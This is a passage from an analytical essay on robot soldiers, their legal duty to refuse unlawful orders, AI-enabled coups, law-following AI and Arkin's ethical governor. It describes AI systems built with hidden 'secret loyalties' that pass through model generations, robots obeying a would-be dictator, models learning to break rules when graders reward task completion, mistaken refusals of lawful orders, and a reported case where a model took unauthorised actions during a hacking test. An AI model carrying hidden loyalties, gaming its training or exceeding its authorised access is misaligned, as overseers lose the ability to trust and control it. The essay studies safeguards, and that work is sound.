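Many orders are unlawful without being obviously so. For example, an officer might order a strike on a warehouse full of ammunition after badly underestimating how many civilians live next door. A soldier who carries out that order has a defence, while one who refuses may be right but may have to prove it at his own trial. The rule is a compromise about blame, made so that soldiers don't need to know the law as well as lawyers do.

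A robot doesn't need to be spared the way a nineteen-year-old recruit does, so a state could demand more of it, and Grimal and Pollard think it should. They point out that the machine could carry databases of the law of armed conflict and would be immune to the threats and pressures of war. These advantages help less than they seem to in the warehouse case, because the dispute there is about how many people live next door, which isn't recorded in any legal database.

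Armies also disagree about which orders a soldier should refuse. Under Australian doctrine, a soldier given an ambiguous order should ask for clarification and, if none comes, follow the law of armed conflict. Canada describes a manifestly unlawful order as one that shocks the conscience of every reasonable person. German doctrine goes further and lets soldiers refuse orders that violate human dignity, serve no military purpose, or demand more than anyone could reasonably expect of them.

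Two officers' refusals over the Iraq war had different outcomes under American and German law. In 2006 Lieutenant Ehren Watada of the US Army refused to deploy because he believed the war was illegal. American military courts have consistently held that the duty to refuse illegal orders doesn't extend to the decision to go to war, and Watada eventually left the army with the worst administrative discharge an officer can receive. In 2003 a German major refused to work on a military software project that he feared would support the same war. Germany's Federal Administrative Court ruled in his favour in 2005 on the ground of freedom of conscience.

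Grimal and Pollard expect programmers to build these national differences into robots. If so, an American robot soldier might refuse to shoot a prisoner but take part in an illegal invasion. Opinio Juris' *Reforming Military Obedience* (2026) argues that the American rule already has this effect on human soldiers and that, by denying them the freedom to refuse when a president exceeds his war powers, it in practice extends those powers past their constitutional limits.

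### Why replacing soldiers could make coups easier

The rally order is manifestly unlawful, and a president who gave it to human troops couldn't be sure they would obey. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that robot soldiers could remove that doubt. Forethought is a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI.

They start from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. Someone has to carry the guns, run the ministries and keep the economy going, and each of those people can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. A would-be dictator has to win over enough of them. They argue that established democracies rarely suffer military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If machines could do the soldiers' work and obeyed one person, that person would no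 longer have to persuade anyone. He wouldn't need to automate the whole army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the rest of the army stayed out of it.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, a democracy ends up with robots loyal to one person without anyone planning a coup. Tension with a rival power is rising, and the army wants robots quickly. The head of state points out, correctly, that he is commander-in-chief, and asks for machines that obey him. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, so nobody knows which the robots will follow until he gives an illegal order.

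A *secret loyalty* is a system's obedience to someone, hidden from the people who deploy it. Forethought worries most about the heads of AI companies. An executive whose AI systems already do most of the company's research could tell them to build a secret loyalty into the next generation, which would then build it into the one after that. Years later, an army might buy robots that descend from those systems. The robots would follow the law in every exercise but later obey the executive instead. A later section covers how well inspectors could find such a loyalty.

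All of this assumes AI far more capable than today's, and armies that hand it a soldier's whole job. It also assumes that human soldiers are a check on their leaders, which history supports with some qualifications.

In August 1991 hardliners in the Soviet leadership seized power and prepared to storm the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin was holding out. Officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit balked at leading the assault, other commanders wavered, and the coup collapsed within three days. Two years earlier in China, Major General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead the 38th Group Army into Beijing against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. His superiors replaced him, and a court later sent him to prison. His army still entered the city, and Chinese troops killed hundreds of people, possibly many more.

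Refusal seems to work when it spreads faster than leaders can find replacements. The Soviet plotters ran out of willing units, while the Chinese leadership had plenty. This strengthens Forethought's argument in one respect, because a modest force of obedient robots could replace the units that refuse. If the Soviet plotters had had a few hundred such robots, the Alpha officers' scruples might not have mattered.

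Yet human armies are not a reliable safeguard against coups. Forethought itself counts more than 200 successful ones between 1950 and 2010, all carried out by people. Robots that dependably refused to take part in a coup would protect a country better than many human armies have. The argument is therefore strong against obedient robots but much weaker against robots that can refuse.

### AI that is loyal only within the law

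O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues make the fullest case for machines of that second kind in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They define law-following AI as AI that serves its principal, the person it works for, only within the law and refuses illegal instructions. They are writing about AI agents, software that could do anything a human expert can do at a computer, and their main concern is domestic government. But some of these agents would steer military drones or give orders to human soldiers, and the idea applies easily to a robot soldier.

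They contrast it with an *AI henchman*, which is loyal to its principal and treats the law purely as a source of risk. A henchman will often obey the law, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit so that the police don't search his car. But it will commit a crime that would help its principal if the chance of getting caught is small. It might also be better at crime than a person, since it wouldn't panic, boast, or betray its principal for a lighter sentence.

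One of the paper's two vignettes is set in 2032. President Palmer is losing to Senator Stephens in the polls but would do much better against Stephens's running mate. She orders a team of military hacking agents called Cyber SEAL Team Six to kill Stephens. The order goes through an AI adviser that can pass orders straight down the chain of command. The agents learn from Stephens's travel plans that his self-driving campaign bus will cross the Mackinac Bridge. They take control of the bus and steer it off the bridge, killing everyone on board, and they copy the coding style of foreign hackers to hide the attack's origin.

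The story reworks a hypothetical from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. United States* (2024), the case that gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. She asked whether a president could now order the navy's SEAL Team Six to assassinate a rival. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan reply that the commandos would have a legal duty to refuse, whatever protection the president might have. The commandos would also risk prison if they obeyed. Prison would not deter AI agents, so unless someone had built them to refuse, no one between the president and the bridge would have a reason to say no.

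Such machines can "follow the law" only if some law applies to them, and at present none does (see the section on responsibility). O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan compare telling an AI to obey the law with telling a cow to. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want the law to recognise AI agents as *legal actors*, which have legal duties but need not have any rights, unlike full legal persons such as adults and companies, which have both. The law already separates rights from duties, since young children have rights but far fewer duties than adults. A knife has no duties because it can't do anything about a stabbing, but O'Keefe and colleagues think that if it could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to.

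Many crimes require intent or knowledge, and people disagree about whether a machine can have either. The article suggests several ways around this. A court could infer a machine's intent from its instructions and written reasoning, much as it infers a person's intent from the evidence. Or the law could disregard the machine's state of mind and require only that it did the forbidden thing and that a reasonable person with the same information would have foreseen the harm.

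The legal-actor idea may be less necessary than it appears. A legislature could forbid armies to field any robot that will do what would be a crime if a soldier did it. That would give engineers much the same target without creating a new legal category. The more important part of the proposal is the duty on the people who build and deploy the machines. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress fund government AI agents only if officials first show that the agents follow the law. Current language models already refuse most plainly unlawful requests, though *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) calls those refusals fragile.

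O'Keefe and colleagues care most that an agent obeys core criminal and constitutional law. They don't require perfect obedience to every law, and would let an agent take some legal risks, as people do. Their proposal still faces serious objections, some of which are stronger when the agent is armed.

### What if nobody agrees what the law is?

A coup can begin as a legal dispute. Two candidates might each claim to have won the presidency, each backed by a court ruling, and each order the robots to secure the legislature. An instruction to "follow the law" would not settle whose orders the robots should obey.

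O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a machine could predict what a court would decide, since courts usually settle legal disputes. The prediction would have to exclude improper influences, so that a robot couldn't treat an act as lawful because it expected the judge to take a bribe. They admit that many questions about executive power, which military action often raises, never reach a court. They also worry that if every robot followed the latest ruling, a single trial judge could redirect an army. One remedy they mention is to send such cases to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

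Forethought finds a danger in each of three approaches. Robots that follow the intentions of a rule's drafters give those drafters hidden power over everyone else. Robots that defer to a committee or a court let that body stage a coup. A fully deferential robot would obey a supreme court that suddenly claimed all the powers of government, whereas human soldiers wouldn't. Robots that rely on their own interpretation of the rules might act on a loophole that no human lawyer would take seriously. Forethought recommends working very hard to find awkward cases in advance, including absurd ones, and testing the robots on all of them.

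That can shrink the problem but won't get rid of it. It helps more that the worst orders are usually clearly illegal, whoever gives them. Even if lawyers argue for months about who won an election, no candidate may lawfully order a massacre at a rally.

### What if the government controls the law?

A US president may not need to break the law, because he can issue interpretations of it that bind the whole executive branch, usually through Justice Department lawyers. Before the rally he might obtain an opinion that the protesters are insurgents and that the army may fire on them. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress could constitutionally require that robots be built to reject such an opinion. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan believe it could, but note that the present Supreme Court is sympathetic to broad claims of presidential power.

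The best reply in a working democracy is that robots should give more weight to the constitution and the courts than to the lawyers who work for the person giving the order. This only helps if the president can't quietly change the robots' legal library. Otherwise, the president could bypass the courts by sending every robot a software update that says protesters are combatants.

The objection is much stronger where the ruler also controls the legislature and the courts. Law-following robots would enforce a dictator's laws more faithfully than people do. They would report dissidents whenever the law required it, even where a person might have protected a neighbour. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that what supports the rule of law in a republic may support "rule by law" in an autocracy, and they do not resolve the problem.

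A partial answer is to add a limit that doesn't depend on the current law. Forethought tentatively suggests banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, so that only human troops could be used against a domestic uprising. The ban would be simple enough for the public to understand, and people would notice if a ruler lifted it. But it would also stop a robot from shooting a gunman who was killing people in a school. It could also fail if the robots couldn't tell citizens from invaders or if a government declared its opponents to be foreigners, and a dictator who bought his own robots would leave it out.

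### What if a robot refuses in the middle of a battle?

The objection most commanders would probably find most persuasive is that a robot able to refuse orders could get soldiers killed. For example, a platoon under fire might call for help, and its robot might refuse to shoot because it has mistaken the attackers for civilians.

Some arithmetic supports them. If one order in a thousand is unlawful, and a robot refuses 95 per cent of unlawful orders and 2 per cent of lawful ones, it would refuse about 21 orders in a thousand, and about 20 of those refusals would be mistakes (999 × 0.02 ≈ 20, against 0.95 correct refusals). A commander who had seen twenty mistaken refusals would want to switch the feature off. The figures are invented, but most refusals will be mistakes whenever unlawful orders are much rarer than the robot's errors.

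It makes sense to have robots refuse orders to fire on a crowd at home more readily than orders in a firefight. Orders to fire on a crowd at home are rare and seldom lawful, so nearly every refusal would be correct. If a robot refused a lawful one by mistake, human officers would usually still have time to step in.

Grimal and Pollard would have robots refuse much more often than that. They propose "robot rules of engagement", under which separate components would each check one aspect of an order. The robot would keep recalculating proportionality and look for signs that the commander was acting out of revenge or self-preservation. If it detected human error, it could reject even an order that complied with the law of armed conflict. They compare this to the anti-stall system that corrects a pilot's mistake.

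The comparison isn't entirely reassuring. Grimal and Pollard mention in a footnote that airlines had to ground the Boeing 737 MAX because of a malfunctioning anti-stall system. It had repeatedly pushed the nose down against the pilots' efforts, and two crashes killed 346 people. Interpreting an order is also harder for a machine than measuring airspeed. A robot that refuses lawful orders because of suspected bad motives is doing much more than following the law, and Grimal and Pollard offer no evidence that a machine could recognise when an order is motivated by revenge.

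### What if enemies take advantage?

If robots never fire on anyone with raised hands, enemy fighters can raise their hands, walk up close and attack. They can also store ammunition under a hospital, or forge a message telling the robots that their orders are illegal.

Human armies already face the first two tricks, and the law addresses both. Pretending to surrender in order to kill is a war crime. Hiding behind civilians doesn't always make a target immune, because the attacker may still strike if the expected harm to the civilians isn't excessive. Robots have an advantage in dealing with false surrenders, because waiting to see whether a surrender is genuine risks a machine rather than a soldier's life.

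Robots running the same software create a new danger, because a single enemy trick may fool ten thousand of them in the same hour. Soldiers react to a trick in different ways and warn each other about it. Keeping the refusal rules secret would make such tricks harder, but then the public couldn't know whether the robots would refuse to fire on a rally. Forethought proposes showing the full rules to several trusted bodies and publishing a version with the sensitive parts removed. That seems a fair compromise, as long as some of those bodies don't answer to the president.

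### What if the machine ends up judging its rulers?

To refuse to join a coup, a robot needs some view of who lawfully holds power. People may reasonably fear this, because a robot that can conclude that the president's order is illegal could also conclude that the president is staging a coup and decide to arrest him.

The usual reply is to separate refusing from acting. A soldier who won't shoot a prisoner has done his duty, and nobody expects him to overthrow the general. A robot could likewise be permitted only to stop. That would keep robots from arresting a president, but a refusal by a whole army is still a political act. If every robot declined to defend the border because of a mistaken reading of the law on war powers, the people who wrote the robots' legal training would in effect have vetoed the country's defence.

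So a country would want some way to overrule a mistaken refusal. But a president planning a coup would want exactly the same thing.

### Four ways to design a refusal

The simplest design, *refuse only manifest illegality*, copies the rule for human soldiers. The robot obeys unless the order is plainly criminal. It would refuse to fire on the rally and would probably carry out the warehouse strike. It would make few mistaken refusals, and officers would find it familiar. But a clever planner can hide a plainly criminal plan by splitting it into orders that each look ordinary. He can order one group of robots to close the exits from the square, another to mark everyone holding a pole as armed, and a third to engage armed persons. Human soldiers can be fooled this way too, but they talk to each other, and one of them may realize what the orders would do together.

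Another possibility is for the robot to obey clear orders, refuse criminal ones and *refer doubtful orders to a human lawyer*, pausing until it gets an answer. This suits the warehouse strike if it can wait an hour, but works badly in a firefight. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an autonomous military system may be out of contact, or may act faster than a commander can intervene, and a lawyer would face the same problems. O'Keefe and colleagues add that AI agents would be much less useful if they had to consult a lawyer over every legal question. Designers would therefore have to choose what the robot does when no answer comes. Holding fire is the better default at home, but in a war the robot might carry on within limits that a lawyer approved before the mission. The lawyer should also be independent, because a president who can dismiss the lawyer can get the answer he wants.

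A design that *requires several people's authorisation* relies less on the machine's judgement. In one version Forethought describes, junior officers each control a small group of robots, so a general can move a large force only by persuading many people. In the other, a large force acts together but needs several approvals, with more required for bigger changes of aim, and a court might be able to veto an unlawful order. Both versions restore some of the human check that robots would otherwise remove. Neither does much to prevent honest mistakes, because officers with the same faulty map will approve the same bad strike, and neither helps if the president appoints everyone whose approval is needed.

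American nuclear launch crews work under a two-person rule, so no single officer can fire a missile. But the president alone can order a launch, and the crews' main task is to confirm that the order is authentic, so the rule doesn't protect the country from a rogue president. A similar rule for robot soldiers would provide that protection only if at least one of the approvals for any use of force at home came from someone the president can't dismiss.

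The remaining design is a robot that *refuses without resisting*. It stops, records the order and its reasons for refusing, and reports them to someone outside the chain of command. It doesn't fight its officers, hide, or prevent anyone from switching it off. Forethought also wants a hard-coded off-switch that humans can operate remotely even if the AI misbehaves. This is the best protection against a robot that judges wrongly or has a secret loyalty, but it gives little protection against a determined ruler, who can switch off the robots that refuse and send others.

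A sensible army would combine these designs differently at home and abroad. On the battlefield, a narrow rule against manifest illegality, together with limits that lawyers have approved beforehand, would avoid most false alarms. When asked to use force against people at home, robots should refuse far more readily and need approval from officials who don't all owe their jobs to the same person. In both settings, a robot that refuses should stop and do nothing more.

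A robot's ability to refuse orders offers little protection if one person can rewrite its software. A president whose robots refused to fire on a rally could order engineers to remove the refusal, then give the order again. Changing what the robots will refuse must therefore require at least as many independent approvals as using them.

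## Can legal rules be written into a robot's software?

A robot can refuse an unlawful order only if someone has put the relevant law into a form its software can use. The best-known attempt is the *ethical governor*, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his team at the Georgia Institute of Technology built in the late 2000s. It blocks a robot's lethal action unless the action meets legal conditions written into its code. It worked in simulation, where the team supplied the facts that a real robot would have to determine itself.

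The US Army Research Office funded the project with a three-year, $300,000 grant. Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear when the Pentagon intended to use the system, or whether it ever would.

### How the ethical governor works

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe the governor as an add-on component between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. It is named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines from running too fast. The rest of the software may choose any attack, but the weapon won't fire unless the governor allows it.

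Besides the proposed attack, the governor receives sensor reports, information from military networks and a stored set of rules. The sensor reports include a label for each possible target, such as "combatant", and a number for how certain that label is. The governor turns all this into true-or-false statements, such as that the target is near a hospital or inside a kill zone, an area where the mission's orders allow attacks. It reevaluates these statements each time the robot proposes to fire.

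The rules are either *prohibitions* or *obligations*. Prohibitions come from the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. One prohibition, which forbids attacks near cultural sites, is coded as "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark", where "discriminated" means identified. Obligations come from the rules of engagement for the specific mission, for example, that the robot must attack enemy convoys.

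The robot may fire only when it has an obligation to, so it has to leave a lawful target alone if its orders don't cover that target. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, chose this rule to make it clearer who is responsible. Before a mission, the operator has to personally approve every ground on which the robot may kill by reading each obligation, ticking a box to accept it and finally typing his name.

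The governor's overall task is to make sure that, for every lethal action ρ the robot carries out,

ρ ∉ P_unethical

In words, the action must not belong to the set of unethical lethal actions. The governor replaces any action that does belong to it with ø, which means not firing. In compact form, the test for permission is:

permit ρ only if (λ ≥ τ) and (every c in C_forbid is false) and (at least one c in C_oblige is true)

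Here λ is the certainty that the target is what the sensors report, τ is the minimum certainty the mission requires, and each c is a coded rule. For an attack to be allowed, the certainty must meet the minimum, at least one obligation must apply, and no prohibition can apply. Someone must also have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and the attack must serve a military purpose.

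Once the governor has given permission, it searches for a weapon and a release point. It begins with the most effective weapon, estimates the harm from each point at which that weapon would destroy the target, and discards any point that breaks a prohibition. It then compares the least harmful option with an allowance that depends on the target's importance. In the prototype, the allowance for civilian harm ranged from none for the least important targets to high for the most important. If the harm exceeds the allowance, the governor tries the next most effective weapon, and if no weapon passes, the robot doesn't fire.

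### A funeral and a convoy

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone hunting enemy troops. They based one scenario loosely on an event in 2006, when the American military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral in Afghanistan.

In the simulation, the drone finds enemy soldiers gathered in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The underlying software is set to attack any enemy it identifies, so it proposes an attack. The governor records that the target is identified, inside the kill zone and near a cultural landmark. Because attacks near cultural sites are prohibited, the governor blocks the attack without checking obligations or weapons, and it reports the rule behind the decision to the commander.

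Another scenario continues through the choice of weapon. The drone finds a convoy with a hospital to the west, a full apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out the attack itself, and the orders require attacks on convoys. The governor rejects release points from which a bomb would damage either building. It chooses one that spares both but could kill the people in the taxi, because those deaths would be within the allowance for that target.

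The taxi case shows a weakness in the search, which stops at the first weapon that meets the allowance. The program checked the bomb first because it had a 90 per cent chance of destroying the convoy. A missile had only a 20 per cent chance, but it endangered civilians within 20 feet instead of 2,000 and might have spared the taxi. (All these figures are invented.) The law requires attackers to take feasible precautions in choosing their weapons, so a lawyer would ask whether the missile was a feasible alternative, but the program stopped at the bomb without checking this.

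Both tests took place in MissionLab, the Georgia Tech laboratory's robot simulator, without real sensors. The team gave the governor the hospital's position, the targets' importance and each weapon's blast radius. Arkin and colleagues also assumed that the robot could identify its targets accurately, which they conceded was beyond the technology of the time in most situations. The tests show that software can apply simple rules correctly when given accurate information, but a governor with an out-of-date map would approve a strike on a new hospital.

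One of the best examples in the governor's favour is the American bombing of the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz in October 2015. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* (Howard, 2023) argues that a drone built on Arkin's model would not have attacked the hospital. That is probably right if the drone had the hospital's coordinates. But the American crew had taken off early, without the list of protected sites, and a drone launched in the same hurry might have lacked it too.

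### Taking weapons away after a mistake

The governor acts before an attack. Arkin's team also built an *ethical adaptor*, which acts afterwards and disables some of a robot's weapons if it has caused more harm than it predicted. The adaptor keeps a running score that the team calls "guilt", though they stress that the robot feels nothing. In simplified form, an attack that goes worse than expected adds this to the score:

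a × (σ₁β₁ + σ₂β₂ + σ₃β₃ + σ₄β₄)

Each β measures one kind of harm, such as civilian deaths or damage to buildings, and each σ is the weight the designer gives that harm. The factor a gets smaller as the mission gets more important.

In the team's test, a robot helicopter bombs an enemy unit after predicting no harm to civilians. Troops on the ground then report two dead civilians, and the robot detects a badly damaged building. The score rises by 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75, where the 50 and the 25 are penalties for civilian casualties and building damage beyond what the target justified. That is enough to disable the bombs. The helicopter attacks its next target with missiles, more civilians die, and the score reaches its limit of 100. All weapons then shut down until an operator overrides the adaptor or people review the mission.

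The team chose the weights arbitrarily and warned against using them on real missions. Civilian deaths that the governor predicted and accepted don't trigger the adaptor. The adaptor also depends on somebody finding out who died, which may be impossible for a drone that has lost its radio link. And it can't help with a weapon like the Harpy, which destroys itself in its only attack. Still, a reusable robot that loses weapons after causing unexpected civilian deaths is safer than one that carries on as before.

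People can overrule the governor too. An operator can instantly stop an attack the governor has approved. Firing despite a prohibition requires two people to enter codes, ideally the operator and his immediate superior, and the system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wise to leave out this second power altogether. That would be the better choice in the case of the president's rally from the previous section, since an operator and his superior may both answer to the president.

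### Could such a robot obey the law better than a soldier?

Arkin built the governor because human soldiers break the law so often. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he is convinced that robots can behave better than people, though he doesn't expect them to behave perfectly. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure. It doesn't get angry or frightened. It could combine information from many sensors faster than a person can, and it need not share the human habit of forcing new information to fit expectations, which he believes helped cause the *Vincennes* disaster. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their crimes, and knowing this might make the soldiers behave better.

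His main evidence about soldiers is a survey of soldiers and Marines deployed in Iraq, which the US Army Surgeon General's office published in 2006.

| Finding | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

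About 10 per cent admitted mistreating noncombatants by needlessly damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone. Seventeen per cent thought all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat people.

These figures are good evidence that armies need more restraint, but we can learn little from them about how often soldiers kill unlawfully, and nothing about how often robots would. A robot wouldn't kick a prisoner out of anger, but it might mistake a farmer's irrigation pipe for a rifle, which few soldiers would do at close range. Arkin himself includes distinguishing combatants from civilians among the "daunting problems remaining". His claim is a reasonable hypothesis until someone measures both kinds of error in similar conditions.

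Some of the advantages he describes don't require autonomy either. A robot that a soldier operates by remote control also has no life to protect, and a governor could block that soldier's unlawful shots. The fair comparison is between an autonomous robot and a remotely operated one with the same safeguards, and the survey isn't useful for making that comparison.

Beating the average soldier may also be too low a standard for the public. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), a report to the Army, describes an online survey in which 66 per cent of respondents wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers. More than half found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take a human life. The respondents were mostly young, educated men who liked technology, so the results may not represent the wider public.

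### Why law is hard to write as rules

Arkin told Robohub that the logic behind his system "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases". In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2022), of the US Military Academy at West Point, argues that people underestimate how hard it is to follow the law, and raises three objections.

A line of computer code specifies exactly what the machine should do in a defined case. Some laws are nearly as precise, but others are as broad as a moral principle, and they may forbid, require or merely permit something. A program has to represent all these kinds of law and how they relate to one another.

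The meaning of legal words also varies. Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" to protect civilians in operations at sea and in the air. This rule can demand a great deal or very little, depending on how strictly "reasonable" is read. People settle such meanings partly through social norms, which differ between communities. A programmer who replaces the word with a number makes a legal decision that the treaty left open.

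Finally, the effect of a rule depends on other rules and on the circumstances. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously". Lawyers have generally read this as a ban on assassination, but nobody could work that out from the word alone. Schieman's other example is the protection of medical vehicles that display the red cross or red crescent. In some counter-insurgency campaigns, the rules of engagement let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles even if they seemed to be carrying wounded people, because fighters often used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. Reconciling the two rules requires knowing what each is for and how the enemy behaves.

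The governor's rule about hospitals, for example, repeats the Fourth Geneva Convention's statement that civilian hospitals may "in no circumstances" be the object of attack, but omits the exception in the next article. A hospital can lose its protection if fighters use it to harm the enemy and ignore a warning to stop. Omitting this exception is safe for civilians because it makes the robot more cautious than the law requires, but omitting an exception to a permission is much more dangerous. If a rule allows attacks on enemy soldiers and doesn't exclude those who have surrendered, the robot will unlawfully kill people even when it follows its code perfectly. Arkin's program does include a step for people who are wounded or have surrendered, but that step works only if the robot recognises a surrender.

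Schieman's objections are strongest against a robot soldier, which would have to apply the whole law in situations that nobody had listed. They matter less for a weapon with a narrow task, such as a drone that attacks only warships on the open sea. The drone needs very few of these rules, and its designers can decide in advance what the difficult words mean.

### Does the robot have to understand the law?

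One reply to Schieman is that a machine doesn't need to understand the law, because if it always behaves as the law requires, the civilians around it are just as safe either way. Schieman is partly sympathetic to this reply.

Schieman's answer concerns machines that learn from examples. Suppose engineers train a robot on thousands of lawful attacks without giving it the rule against targeting civilians. It may learn something close to that rule, such as not attacking civilians in the kinds of places that appeared in the training data. Nobody could be sure which rule it had learned, because people can't easily read what a trained network has stored, and the difference might show only in a situation unlike the examples. He adds that under criminal law, intentions matter as well as conduct.

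The point about intentions matters little here, because the legal duties fall on the commander and the machine only needs to behave reliably. The worry about unfamiliar situations is much more serious, because it concerns that reliability. Schieman was also writing about the AI of several years ago. Newer language models can read the law in ordinary language, and the next section examines whether they follow it.

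A lawyer can check written rules. In *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues express missions and their limits in a command language that people can read. Howard accepts that nobody can write a rule for every contingency, and he wants to add machine learning so that robots develop moral habits somewhat as children do. Arkin objects that such a robot couldn't justify its choices or be predicted reliably. Howard replies that people are unpredictable too and often invent their justifications afterwards. That is true, but an army could copy one robot's bad habits to a thousand others along with its software, which it can't do with a soldier's habits.

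### Operating limits

Compliance by constraint, introduced in the first section, is a simpler method. It relies on *operating limits*, which are fixed bounds on where, when and for how long a weapon may act, and against what kinds of target. They can also cap the number of attacks, and a person may keep the power to cancel.

For example, Howard says a pilot can release the British Brimstone missile in an autonomous mode in which it finds and strikes a target by itself, but only inside a set field of fire. It only has to tell tanks from passenger vehicles within that area. Arkin's governor also relied on limits. People had to confirm its kill zones and approve the types of target before the mission.

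| Limit | How the machine applies it | Legal duty it supports | What the commander must still judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Compares its position with a stored boundary | Distinction, by keeping the weapon away from known civilian places | Whether civilians are inside the boundary or may enter it |
| Duration | Disarms when a timer runs out | Precautions, by keeping attacks close in time to the commander's latest information | How quickly conditions could change |
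| Target type | Attacks only what matches a stored profile | Distinction, by ruling out most other objects | Whether everything that matches is a lawful target there |
| Number of attacks | Counts its strikes and stops at the maximum | Precautions, by limiting the harm from a repeated error | Whether each permitted attack would be proportionate |
| Human cancellation | Stops when it receives a signal | The duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful | Whether someone will notice the problem in time and be able to reach the weapon |

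Most of these limits are easy to test, but they can still fail. An enemy who sends false navigation signals can make a weapon miscalculate its position, and jamming can block an order to cancel an attack. A weapon that loses contact with its operator should therefore usually stop attacking.

A cap on attacks is useful even when nobody can make the weapon more accurate. If each attack has a 5 per cent chance of hitting the wrong target, a weapon limited to three attacks has about a 14 per cent chance of making at least one mistake (1 − 0.95³). With twenty attacks, the chance is about 64 per cent. These figures assume that the errors are independent. The cap helps even more if they aren't, because a weapon that mistakes every school bus for a troop carrier can hit at most three buses.

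An attack can stay within the limits and still be unlawful. The robot that killed the family on the farm road was inside its permitted area and hours, and was attacking what it had classified as permitted targets. The boundary and the timer therefore didn't protect the family, though a maximum of one attack might have saved some of them, and a sergeant watching a camera might have saved them all.

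The commander must also judge proportionality, unless the limits exclude civilians and civilian property so thoroughly that no such judgment is needed, as is possible at sea or in an empty desert. In a town, a commander might be able to judge every possible attack in advance only if the area and time were limited so tightly that the robot could do little of its mission. This problem would arise constantly with a robot soldier, because an army would want it for long and varied work among civilians, which tight limits rule out.

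## Do AI models trained to follow the law actually follow it?

A robot soldier that can't rely on tight operating limits would probably need a language model to work out what the law allows. The best language models can recall the rules of war well and usually apply them correctly to written descriptions of battles. But they recommend something unlawful in roughly one case in ten, and some have attacked computer systems without permission. Models small enough to run inside a robot do much worse.

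### How developers give a model legal limits

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing, which includes laws and court decisions but also a lot about breaking the law. Developers then train it to behave as they prefer. In *reinforcement learning*, a grader scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If graders give low scores to answers that help with crimes, the model learns to refuse similar requests. OpenAI says its improvements for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, ranged from the choice of training text to this grading.

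Training changes how a model tends to behave, but it can't guarantee what the model will do in a situation unlike those it trained on. Training may also teach a model to break rules if the grader rewards finished tasks without noticing how the model finished them. Developers can also train a model so that they can adjust how readily it refuses. For example, OpenAI can make Astra refuse more requests from users it flags as potentially high-risk. An army could use something similar to make robots refuse more readily at home than abroad, but whoever controlled the setting could also make the robots refuse less.

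Developers also write specifications that describe how a model should behave. According to *Law-Following AI*, leading companies already instruct their agents to follow the law. A published specification gives outsiders a standard to check the model against, but it doesn't make the model comply.

Whoever deploys the model can add instructions in ordinary language, so an army could give a robot new rules of engagement overnight without retraining it. But instructions have gaps, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in one of its own exercises. It tested seven models' hacking skills on simulated networks, across 122 runs. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but OpenAI reports that they didn't explain how the agents could use the open internet. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor,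 took two unauthorised actions while looking for a way into the simulated network. AISI thinks the gap in the instructions may have contributed.

A developer can also have a second model check each proposed action and block the unlawful ones. This checker resembles Arkin's ethical governor but can read ordinary language. It can stop an unlawful action even when the first model's training has failed, but only if it recognises the action as unlawful. In *WARBENCH*, a test of language models in military decisions, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models judge whether 27 such decisions were legal. On their own, the models agreed with human experts 71 per cent of the time on average and judged 20 per cent of the lawful decisions to be unlawful. When they used checklists that military lawyers had drawn up from the law, agreement rose to 89 per cent and the share of lawful decisions judged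 unlawful fell to 6 per cent. The sample is small, but it suggests that a checker needs lawyers to do much of the legal analysis in advance.

### Knowing the law

A model may know a rule but fail to see that it applies, or see that it applies and break it anyway. Knowing the law is easier to test than recognizing when it applies or obeying it, and models' legal knowledge has improved quickly. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in spring 2025.

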